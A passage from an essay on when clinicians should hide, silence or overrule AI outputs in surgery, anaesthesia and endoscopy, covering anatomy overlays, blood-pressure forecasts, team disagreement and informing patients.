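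The arithmetic is much less favourable than in the knee experiment, because the mistake is rare. Major injuries occur in about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. Suppose the rate is three per 1,000 without an overlay, and an overlay would prevent half of these. It would still do more harm than good if it misled surgeons into causing an injury in just two of the other 997 operations. A trial would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the injury rate.

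Current evidence falls far short of that. Of the 39 reports that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 had tested the software only offline or on data from the same source, and six had shown that it could run during operations. None showed fewer injuries. Surgeons could use the most help in difficult operations, with inflammation or bleeding, but researchers have often left these out of their studies. Cosma and colleagues would therefore limit overlays that label anatomy to research or closely supervised use, and they reject any display that implies permission to cut.

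Showing the overlay only on request won't help a surgeon under a visual illusion, because she feels sure of what she sees and won't ask for it. It might be better for her to identify the structures aloud on the image without the overlay, then look at the overlay briefly before cutting. If the two differ, she stops and checks by other means, such as an X-ray of the ducts or a second surgeon's opinion. Even if they match, she still has to complete the usual safety checks.

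Used this way, the overlay can give the surgeon a reason to delay a cut but not a reason to make one. A false disagreement delays the operation by a few minutes, while a correct one may prevent a permanent injury, so the rule works much better here than for an overlay that guides the knife. The remaining danger is that false agreement could make her hurry through the checks. She should also be able to clear the overlay immediately at any point, because even a correct outline can cover bleeding.

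### A warning of falling blood pressure

A forecast of low blood pressure is easier to act on safely, because the anaesthetist can check the patient first and adjust most treatments afterwards. She may also have good reasons to discount the forecast, since one built around a single fixed threshold can miss differences between patients. A nurse whom Clark and colleagues interviewed said that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but quite abnormal for some patients.

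How long a clinician can safely silence an alert depends on how much warning it gives. The Hypotension Prediction Index warns of low blood pressure at most 15 minutes ahead. With that much warning, a two-minute silence would still leave 13 minutes to act, but a 15-minute silence could leave none. Some warnings come much closer to the drop in blood pressure, which is a reason to keep the silence short.

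Making the forecast impossible to hide would be hard to justify, since nobody has shown that it prevents organ damage. The third position is most convincing for the measured pressure and its alarm, because they show what is happening to the patient now, and the surgeon and nurses may be relying on the anaesthetist to notice it. But these are an ordinary measurement and alarm, not an AI prediction.

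### When the team disagrees

Hiding the output affects everyone who shares the screen. Physicians who helped Mastrianni and colleagues design their trauma display wanted the whole team to see it, so that everyone would have the same understanding of the patient. But a shared display also lets everyone see when someone goes against the AI. A surgical resident said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Another resident expected going against the AI to be hard but possible, since doctors already disagree with test results.

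The person doing the procedure should decide what AI output appears on the screen she is working from, because she has to work around anything that blocks her view. If a trainee is operating, the supervisor should decide, because they are responsible for both the trainee and the patient. A second monitor would settle many disputes about hiding AI output. The surgeon could remove the overlay from her own screen while an assistant kept it in view on the other, and the anaesthetist would control the blood-pressure forecast whatever the surgeon thought of it.

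The assistant then needs to know when to speak up. Reporting every box would bring back the interruptions that the endoscopist had removed, while reporting only boxes that persist would avoid most of those interruptions. Before an irreversible step, anyone in the room should be able to ask for a pause and another look. A junior colleague is more likely to ask if the hospital has said in advance that she may. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend policies that state how an AI tool affects each team member's authority and liability.

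Cosma and colleagues also want hospitals to define how staff record disagreement with the AI. These records would help reviewers find bad predictions, but they could also end up in court. If staff wrote a short factual note for every serious disagreement, whoever turned out to be right, the records would at least not single out the cases that ended badly.

### What to tell the patient

AI can matter to patients even when they never see the screen. In the World Endoscopy Organization's survey, *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, about two thirds of patients felt more comfortable leaving a polyp in place if AI supported the decision. This suggests that many patients would want to know whether AI had played a part, though it doesn't show that they want to hear about every time a clinician pauses the AI.

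Endoscopists should discuss the software with patients before the procedure, since a sedated patient can't take part in a decision halfway through. The endoscopist could explain that software may help look for polyps, that it finds more small growths but hasn't been proved to prevent cancer, and that the endoscopist may hide its output at times. A patient who wants to avoid extra follow-up for small growths could then refuse the software. A patient who strongly wants it should learn beforehand if the endoscopist normally works without it.

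Hiding the AI's boxes for a minute during a polyp removal needs no separate consent, any more than changing the light does. But if the AI was meant to be on and the team discovers afterwards that it was off for most of the search, the patient didn't get the examination she agreed to. The team should tell her, because it could affect when she wants her next colonoscopy, and explain how little difference it probably made. The doctor should also tell her if an AI label was a reason for leaving a polyp behind, since any consequences would affect her health.
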